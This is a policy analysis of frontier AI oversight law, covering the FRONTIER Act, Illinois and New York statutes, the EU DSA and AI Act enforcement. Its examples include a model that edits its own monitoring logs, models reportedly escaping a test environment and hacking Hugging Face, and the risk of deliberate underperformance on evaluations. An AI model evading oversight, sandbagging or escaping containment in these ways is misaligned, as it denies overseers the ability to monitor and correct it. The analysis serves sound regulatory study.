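The uncertainty of AI tests is the hardest feature to handle, because it makes evaluators more likely both to refer too little and to refer too much. An evaluator that finds a model editing its own logs in a simulation can reasonably wonder whether the model would do the same in real use. That doubt is an honest reason to wait, but also a convenient excuse for not referring. If no harm follows, nobody will know whether the finding was real, so *q* is probably low. But if evaluators fear the penalty enough, the same doubt gives them a reason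 to refer every odd result.

Takáts's equations show how much the test's accuracy matters. Suppose again that 1% of cases are real, and that testing costs the evaluator nothing extra because the client pays for it. If the test is right 90% of the time, the largest fine that produces selective reporting is about 74 times the smallest, so a legislature could easily set one that works. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the largest is just over twice the smallest, and a fine slightly outside that range produces either no reports or far too many. More accurate tests would therefore make a referral duty much easier to write and the referrals more reliable.

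Under the current tests and bill, IVOs seem more likely at first to refer too little than too much, because an IVO would have a lot to lose by referring a model and little chance of being caught if it didn't. This could reverse quickly if a catastrophe happened after an evaluator had seen it coming and not referred the model. Congress would probably respond with heavy penalties, and evaluators might then start to refer too much, as banks do.

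## Must a developer carry out the measures an evaluator recommends?

Developers generally do not have to carry out an evaluator's recommendations. AISMA does not even require a developer to answer its auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to answer its IVO within two weeks, but it would not penalise the developer for refusing to carry out the recommendations, only for answering late. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms rather than AI developers, goes a little further by making companies justify each refusal. After its first audit under that law, the social network X refused its auditor's recommendations on the most serious risks and then hired a different auditor.

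### Recommendations in Illinois

An AISMA auditor makes recommendations only if the developer has materially departed from the act's rules on frameworks. They cover how the developer could improve its "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor who found that a model could edit its own logs might therefore have nothing to recommend if the developer had promised only to review the logs.

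The act's section on audits, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, reply to them or explain why it ignored them. The penalties section in the engrossed version covers skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making false statements, failing to report a critical safety incident and breaking the developer's own framework, but not ignoring a recommendation.

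A developer that is free to decline a recommendation can still be sued over the deviation that prompted it. Suppose a developer promised to review the logs of one job in a hundred but has been reviewing one in three hundred. The auditor reports this and recommends that a senior manager check the numbers every week. The developer doesn't have to introduce the check, but it has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can sue over that. The developer would also have to be more careful about what it tells the public, because AISMA forbids materially false statements about compliance with a framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It would be hard for the developer to claim good faith if it said it was complying after the auditor had told it otherwise.

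The developer could also respond more cheaply by lowering the promise in its framework to one job in three hundred and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. This would not excuse the earlier breach, but next year's auditor would hold the developer to the weaker promise. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would work much the same way, except that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might be able to rule out the weaker promise.

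### The FRONTIER Act's 30 days

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO's report would have to include any corrective actions needed to meet the bill's safety standard, which requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The report would start an exchange with fixed deadlines. These would be shorter after a supplemental report, which an IVO would file when, for example, an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

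| Step | After an ordinary report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

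Suppose an IVO recommends moving the editable logs to a separate system that the model can't reach, and the developer receives the report on 3 June. The developer must reply by 17 June, and it writes that it will leave the logs where they are but review twice as many of them. By 24 June, the IVO's lead assessor signs an opinion that this is inadequate because the model can edit the extra logs too. By 3 July, the Under Secretary has the opinion, a summary of the IVO's findings and a copy of the developer's framework. The developer has done everything the sequence requires, even though the model can still edit the logs.

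The outcome might be no better if the developer had agreed to move them, because the bill does not require a developer to carry out its own plan, even one the IVO has approved. Ordinarily, the developer doesn't have to send the plan to the Under Secretary, although it must describe its intended actions to her after a supplemental report. This looks like a drafting slip, and she could correct it by regulation. Until then, the bill's penalty for material misrepresentations in what the developer sends the Under Secretary might not cover a promise that appears only in a letter to the IVO.

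The Under Secretary could order a special assessment to find out whether the developer had made the repair. If it hadn't, the assessment would confirm that the problem remained but would give her no new power to make the developer fix it.

### Could a refusal count as a violation?

The penalties apply to a developer that breaks any of seven listed subsections or misrepresents something material in its report to the Under Secretary. The seven subsections include requirements to hire an IVO, give it access, follow the sequence above and publish the redacted report. The subsection on the IVO's recommendations is not one of the seven.

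A government lawyer could still argue that refusing a recommendation breaks the law. The developer has to describe what it will do "to implement the corrective actions recommended", which seems to imply that it will do something. Another clause refers to the section's "corrective action obligations", so the drafters may have thought the section created such obligations. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, and developers have no licence, so it probably refers to corrective action by the IVO. Even if the Under Secretary used it to make a rule for developers, the list of penalties does not include breaches of her rules.

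The clause on revoking licences is the best evidence against the lawyer's argument. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO found the weakness, recommended adequate corrective actions, and can show that the developer's failure to implement them was to blame. So the drafters foresaw that a developer might ignore good advice, and they protected the IVO in that situation but set no penalty for the developer. An attorney general could ask a court to order compliance with the section, but under the bill as written, the court could probably order only the missing paperwork.

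The same clause gives IVOs a reason to recommend too much. An IVO that asks for 40 corrective actions is more likely to be able to say later that it asked for the right one. The developer would then have a fair excuse for refusing some of them, and the Under Secretary would struggle to tell which refusals were dangerous.

If a developer refused to make an important repair, officials could respond indirectly. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, but only if the catastrophic risk was imminent. The Under Secretary could try to add the repair to the minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, since breaking a framework does carry a penalty. That would require a slow public rulemaking, and developers might argue that she may only decide which topics a framework must discuss.

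Public pressure would be weaker than it could be, because the developer must publish a redacted version of the IVO's report but does not have to publish its own reply or the IVO's opinion on that reply. A journalist could learn that the IVO wanted the logs moved without learning that the developer had refused.

Lawsuits might worry the developer more. The bill protects IVOs, but not developers, from most claims after a catastrophe, and a written refusal to make the repair that would have prevented the disaster would be damaging evidence in court. A cautious company might carry out most recommendations for this reason alone. A company that considers a catastrophe very unlikely, or expects to be bankrupt after one anyway, has less reason to worry about being sued.

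### Fathom's request, and the case for letting developers choose

The bill's supporters have noticed the gap. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Its one named priority for improvement was giving the government more tools to push companies to close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". It did not specify the tools. Fathom had good reason to praise the bill, so its criticism deserves some weight, although stronger powers would also make the IVOs it promotes more important.

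There are good reasons not to make IVOs' recommendations binding, even though that would be the simplest tool. A developer usually knows its own systems better than an evaluator does, and a repair that looks simple from outside may cause problems elsewhere. Even Anthropic's own repair to Fable 5 in June, made under government pressure, stopped the attack but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. If an IVO dictated the repair, it would have to judge its own design six months later, and the developer would blame it if the repair failed. Courts might also object to one private company giving another legally binding orders.

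Making recommendations binding might weaken them. An IVO would come under enormous pressure over the wording of a recommendation that could cost its client a billion dollars. Fathom argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules, and a mandatory measure could become outdated for the same reason.

All of this supports letting the developer choose how to fix the problem, but not letting it leave the problem unfixed. The FRONTIER Act already makes this distinction, because the IVO's second opinion is about whether the developer's own plan is adequate, even if the plan differs completely from what the IVO recommended. Congress could build on that by letting a public official, the Under Secretary, settle disputes over a plan's adequacy. If an IVO found a plan inadequate, she could hear both sides and, if she agreed with the IVO, order the developer to meet the standard by a certain date in whatever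 way it chose.

She would still have to apply a standard that nobody can measure precisely, against a developer that would often have more experts than she did. This might not matter much in a case like the editable logs, since it is hard to argue that a monitoring system should let the model it monitors rewrite the evidence. It would be a serious problem in a dispute over whether a model gives slightly too much help with biology.

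### How the Digital Services Act handles recommendations

The DSA is the closest working example of such a system. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is obeying the act. Some of the duties are concrete, such as confirming receipt when a user reports illegal content. The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or civic debate, are much closer to AI safety work.

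When the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends measures. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to take due account of them and adopt an "audit implementation report" within one month. If the platform does not implement a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken to fix the problem.

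The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to give reasons for refusing a recommendation. Unlike the DSA, though, it would have the evaluator give a second opinion on whether the company's response is good enough. More importantly, a DSA auditor checks for breaches of the law. A platform that refuses a recommendation remains liable for the breach, and the European Commission can fine it. But an IVO could find safeguards inadequate even if the developer had broken no law.

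### What the first two rounds of audits found

Most platforms did fairly well on individual obligations but badly overall. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 84% of services received a negative overall opinion in the first round, published in late 2024, and 83% in the second, a year later. The share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%. The overall figures are much higher because failing a few obligations is generally enough for a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these services itself, so it is not a neutral observer.

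These percentages seem to leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the first-round results for all 19 services. Its figures add up to 132 cases, out of about 1,300, in which a service met an obligation only partly or not at all, and another 110 in which the auditor reached no conclusion. The travel site Booking.com accounted for 30 of the 110.

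In 53 of the 110 cases, the auditor gave no verdict because the Commission was already investigating. Auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. The accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions for this reason in its audit of Facebook, and *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows it. A government investigation can therefore leave the issues that worry the government most without a verdict from the outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for IVOs, but neither did the DSA, and auditors effectively created one.

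Nobody seems to have published a count of how many recommendations the platforms accepted. We do know that X refused some.

The fall in negative opinions suggests that platforms acted on many of the other recommendations. Negative opinions on the systems that choose what users see fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% depending on the obligation. But negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform has decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. KPMG found little evidence that platforms' quick fixes to their moderation systems would last.

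Some of the improvement may not be real. The second round included four services that had not been audited before, and X had a new auditor. X failed nine obligations in the first round, according to Zornetta's table, and none in the second, according to KPMG.

### How X dealt with an unwelcome audit

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, commented on matters the Commission was investigating, while the other firms stayed silent on them. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only first-round auditor to give a platform negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

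X refused to implement the recommendations on systemic risk. It gave reasons, as the DSA requires: the Commission was still investigating, the meaning of the obligations was uncertain, and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. Albert calls this a weak excuse, but it met the requirement to give reasons, and Article 37 does not require anyone to decide whether a platform's reasons are good.

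X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to give opinions on matters under investigation. BDO gave no opinion on those matters. The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and there can be good reasons to do so, but X disliked its audit and ended up with a more cautious auditor. The FRONTIER Act would not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after an unfavourable opinion either, but the Under Secretary would already have the first IVO's full report and could order another assessment to check its findings.

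### Mild recommendations are easy to accept

X's auditor was unusually critical. According to Albert, most of the recommendations other platforms received on systemic risk were vague and procedural. The DSA requires a platform to assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, the sort of advice a platform can accept by writing a document. The auditors did not say whether the platform should have assessed a particular feature in the past year.

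One reason is that auditors avoided deciding what the law requires. Holznagel found that EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. EY often used Meta's own definitions instead. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta's threshold was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Meta that a definition was too lenient.

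An AI auditor checking a developer against its own framework would be in a similar position. IVOs would have a better reason to be specific, because a vague recommendation might not protect their licence if something went wrong. But they would have few settled standards to apply, and their clients could hire somebody else.

### The Commission has relied on its own investigations

By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. It had concluded three of them. Two ended with binding commitments from the platform. In the third, the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

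The Commission based that fine on its own findings rather than an audit. It had been investigating the matter since 2023, before the first auditors reported. The audit might not have helped it much anyway. Although FTI criticized X on other points, it had found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary conclusion, as Zornetta notes. When the Commission fined X, it had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk, the issue on which FTI had been most critical more than a year earlier.

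There seems to be no published case in which the Commission has punished a platform for refusing an auditor's recommendation or for giving poor reasons for a refusal. But the Commission and national regulators spent much of 2025 reviewing the first round of audits and risk assessments to identify the most common risks, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025).

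## What can a government order a developer to do after a report?

American states can fine a developer that breaks its reporting duties or its own safety framework, but their frontier AI laws give them no power to take a dangerous model out of use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but only if a catastrophe were imminent. The European Commission has had broader powers since August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. By early December it had publicly done no more than request information, though it was reportedly about to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI.

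### Fines in Illinois and New York

In Illinois and New York, a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Attorney General can sue under AISMA, so an auditor whose findings the developer ignored can't, and neither can someone harmed by a model.

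Most of the violations concern paperwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) mentions failing to publish or send a required document, skipping the audit and failing to report a critical safety incident. New York's similar list includes a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The state's pending audit bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would add breaches of the bill's own rules, such as refusing to let officials inspect a verifier's report.

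The provision on frameworks matters most here because it covers how a developer runs its models as well as what it files. Illinois also has such a provision, but developers there don't need a framework until January 2028.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. A large frontier developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so $3 million is at most about 0.6% of its annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The total could be much larger if a court counted each broken promise separately, but the New York clause does not specify how to count, so a developer that skipped 300 log reviews might have committed one violation or 300.

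The clause also mentions only money. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a separate statute, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop persistent illegality by any business. A court might therefore order a developer to start keeping its promises, but it probably could not order the developer to make better ones. If a developer promised only to review its logs, and did so, the state could do nothing about the model's ability to edit them.

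### Fines and injunctions under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke its framework for 100 days could owe $100 million. The U.S. Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. For example, if a compliance auditor reported that a developer had stopped reviewing its logs, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the reviews to resume. An IVO's recommendations could not be enforced this way, because refusing them is not a violation.

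State attorneys general who had opted in could bring the same kinds of case, but not once the US Attorney General had sued the developer over the same violation. Any state case already under way would then have to stop, and it could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore block state cases by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly.

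The bill would also bar states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It doesn't define "new", so it is unclear whether the laws California, New York and Illinois have already passed would survive. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, which suggests that the sponsors want to displace those laws. The state fines described above could then disappear.

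Under a further provision, a large developer could not develop or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This requirement is weaker than it looks because the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO, and would apply to development and internal use as well as public release. The Secretary could act without an IVO referral, using an incident report or information from an intelligence agency.

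A narrow order could bar particular users, uses or channels of access, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. In the example of the editable logs, the Secretary could let the developer keep selling the model to the public but forbid it to run jobs on the company's own servers until it could no longer edit the logs.

Under the bill, the Secretary can quickly issue a provisional order, then a final order with a fuller justification. In the invented case above, an IVO referred a model on Friday 22 March 2030 because the model was attacking an electricity company. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order the following Monday.

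| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | As soon as the developer receives it | 25 March |
| Developer applies for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order | By 4 April |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of receiving the application | By 4 May |
| Secretary issues a final order | While the provisional order is still in force | 8 May |
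| Provisional order would otherwise lapse | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner | By 9 May |
| Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue | 6 August |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. A model already attacking a power company would probably justify skipping it.

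At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must give the developer all the information it is based on. However, the Secretary decides the outcome and can choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Developers may find it easier to get an order narrowed than overturned.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, which the assessment must then apply. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

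Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would end the imminent risk. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to making an evaluator's recommendation binding, because the Secretary could use the order to repeat the IVO's advice about moving the logs, which would give the developer a strong reason to follow it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the risk is no longer imminent, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

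An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Otherwise, a developer could obey the order for one version and then connect a slightly retrained one. A new model trained independently would need its own order or an amendment to the old one.

Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully broke one, or directed somebody else to, could also be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Executives could face these penalties personally, which would probably worry a rich company's managers more than the daily fines would.

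A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except by claiming that section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. In the example, the developer would ordinarily have to wait until 8 May, 44 days after the order took effect. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would then hear the case quickly, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which courts defer considerably to officials on technical questions.

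### The only federal route, with an exception

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other means would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

The drafters may have been thinking of the export control order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. That order reportedly did not explain the threat. Section 8 would have required the order to describe the danger and the preliminary reasons for acting, and the Secretary to send Congress a copy within three days.

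But the clause applies only if the government is acting because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have struggled to present Amazon's modest finding about Fable 5 as evidence of one. They could have made a weaker claim, for example that foreigners should not have access to such a capable model, and used export controls as before, avoiding section 8. An official with a weak case would therefore face fewer restrictions than one with a strong case.

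A court could consider reasons beyond the official one, because the clause also covers actions based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. But that would take time, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days.

### What the European Commission can require

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models as three steps of increasing severity. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it require the developer to act.

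The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office can use formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Commission can conduct an evaluation either to check whether a developer is complying with the act, if the documents it supplied are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

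Procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026 give these evaluators much better access than most private ones have had. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing.

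This could change what an evaluation can detect. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, Uuk (2026) pointed to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR had warned that its tests were not robust to a model deliberately underperforming, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

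Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a developer that fails to comply can be fined.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce risk only after its own evaluation of the model. If METR discovered the editable logs during private work for a developer and told the AI Office, the Commission would still have to evaluate the model first, although it could appoint METR to help. When choosing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months, and many of the most experienced evaluators have had such contracts.

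Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, which the Commission can require where it is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for removing a model from the market than for making the developer repair it. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

If the developer offers to make repairs during what the act calls a structured dialogue, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer doesn't keep its commitment.

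### Urgent measures and fines in the EU

The new rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and evidence that appears to show a breach of the act. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to an American emergency order. The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people, but the Commission couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer seems to have broken no rule.

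The Commission can use this power only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary when he saw the draft, because investigations of complex models can take a long time and the danger may become clear halfway through. The Commission kept the limit in the final text. It could still require a withdrawal under Article 93 after opening proceedings, so the limit may make little practical difference.

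The interim power may also be open to challenge. It appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted, but not in Articles 92 or 93 of the act. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators did not grant.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's owner. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

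The EU currently has no clear way to fine a developer more for each day it delays. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but neither the act nor the new rules set out when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but it did not. A very large developer might rather risk one fine months or years later than withdraw its best product now.

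### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major use of these powers concerns incidents that the developers disclosed themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed the three cases involving Claude described earlier. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

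On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not by itself require either company to change anything, and the Commission could apparently no longer order interim measures over the same conduct once it had done so.

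Both companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act has exemptions for research and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as replying that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that they do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission could also rely on Article 55 of the act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the systemic risks from developing them.

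If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would begin only after some of the most dangerous testing is over. The official's answer is only a little better, because officials would have to wait for a model to escape. An evaluator who found editable logs in an unreleased model could warn the AI Office, but the office might not yet have the power to act.

Staffing may matter as much as the law. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small and cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Any decision against the two companies could also worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

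### Why evaluators can't issue the orders themselves

An evaluator that discovers an imminent danger could stop it sooner if it didn't have to persuade an official first. American and European courts have both set limits on giving private organisations that kind of power.

In the United States, private bodies may advise the government and do much of the work, as long as an official really controls the decision. The main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix wages and working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, change or reject them. It applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned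 a private company that calculates how much telecoms firms should pay towards a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. The court accepted this arrangement because a federal agency has the final say.

A more recent lower-court case involves a body more like an IVO. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. In 2023 it tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional and blocked the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. If an IVO could suspend a model on its own authority, the developer would make the same argument. The same appeals court would hear challenges to emergency orders under section 8.

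The equivalent European rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that made steelmakers share the cost of imported scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision. It could not delegate wide discretion, because decisions would then be made by people the treaty had not made responsible for them.

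The court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it allowed the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each ban. But that ruling concerned a public agency. The AI Act stays well within the *Meroni* rule because outside experts evaluate models for the Commission, which decides what to require of developers.

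These cases allow a stronger role than the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO. For example, an IVO could draft an emergency order that takes effect as soon as an official approves it. Deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks is also a political judgement, and it would be odd to leave the final decision to a company that the developer chose and pays.

### Could an emergency order come too late?

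Many serious findings would not justify an order under section 8, because the risk must be catastrophic and imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, argues that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. Three of the bill's four types of critical safety incident require no harm, so the Commerce Department would receive reports of stolen model weights, deceptive models and losses of control, but it could suspend few of the models involved.

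When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, one of them, Representative Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would have required a report on that incident, the attack on Hugging Face. But the Secretary could have suspended the model only if officials could show that it presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

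Supporters of the bill can fairly point out that the Secretary can act on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment, and can stop a model during development, before anyone outside the company uses it. A bold Secretary could also rely on the bill's broad definition of "imminent" to act fairly early, though a cautious one would worry that a court might read the word more narrowly.

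None of this helps once the developer has published the model's weights or somebody has stolen them. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it, but it could not retrieve the copies. The useful time to act on such a model is before release, when the evidence of danger is usually weakest.

A lower threshold for milder orders would be more useful than a looser definition of "imminent". The Commission can already require a developer to reduce a systemic risk without showing that disaster is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would have few options between a fine for late paperwork and an order to suspend or restrict the model.

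### Could a government misuse emergency orders?

The same powers could also be too easy to use. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult her, but doesn't need her agreement. An administration that disliked a developer could suspend its best model for up to 45 days before any court could consider whether the facts justified it, and a competitor might gain a lot of customers in that time. The government would not have to publish the provisional order.

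The US government has recently stretched another emergency power. Since 1935, the Federal Power Act has allowed temporary federal control over parts of the electricity system in emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025). The Trump administration has used this power to keep open coal and gas plants that their owners planned to close. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running for 90 days, and it has since renewed the order more than once. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that such orders differ significantly from historical practice and have a doubtful legal basis. Final orders under section 8 would also last 90 days and be renewable.

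The best reply is that the government can already impose such restrictions with fewer safeguards, as it did to Anthropic in June. Section 8 would add written reasons, a hearing, notice to Congress and eventually a judge. It would also bar a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed, so the Secretary couldn't avoid the courts by renewing orders indefinitely. These protections would be more convincing if the exclusivity clause also covered restrictions based on lesser dangers.

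They also do little to stop officials from threatening developers with orders. The Secretary must usually offer the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, and Congress learns of an order only after it is issued. During that interval, an official could demand concessions unrelated to the danger, and a developer facing the loss of its main product might agree. There would then be no order for Congress or a court to examine. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress each notice as well as each order would at least leave a record.

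## Must a minister answer an evaluator's report?

A minister usually does not have to answer an evaluator's report. No frontier AI law in the United States, Britain or Australia requires a minister to answer an outside evaluator's findings, and the FRONTIER Act would not create such a duty. An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have no deadline for deciding what to do. The EU's AI Office must decide within two weeks what to do about an alert from its scientific panel, but other evaluators have no right to a decision.

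Ministers in some other fields have to answer. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to the country's crash investigators, and the British government must reply to its climate advisers every autumn. These duties work fairly well at producing answers when one persistent body questions one minister, but a minister can answer on time for years without doing what the advisers recommend.

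### The Secretary's missing deadline

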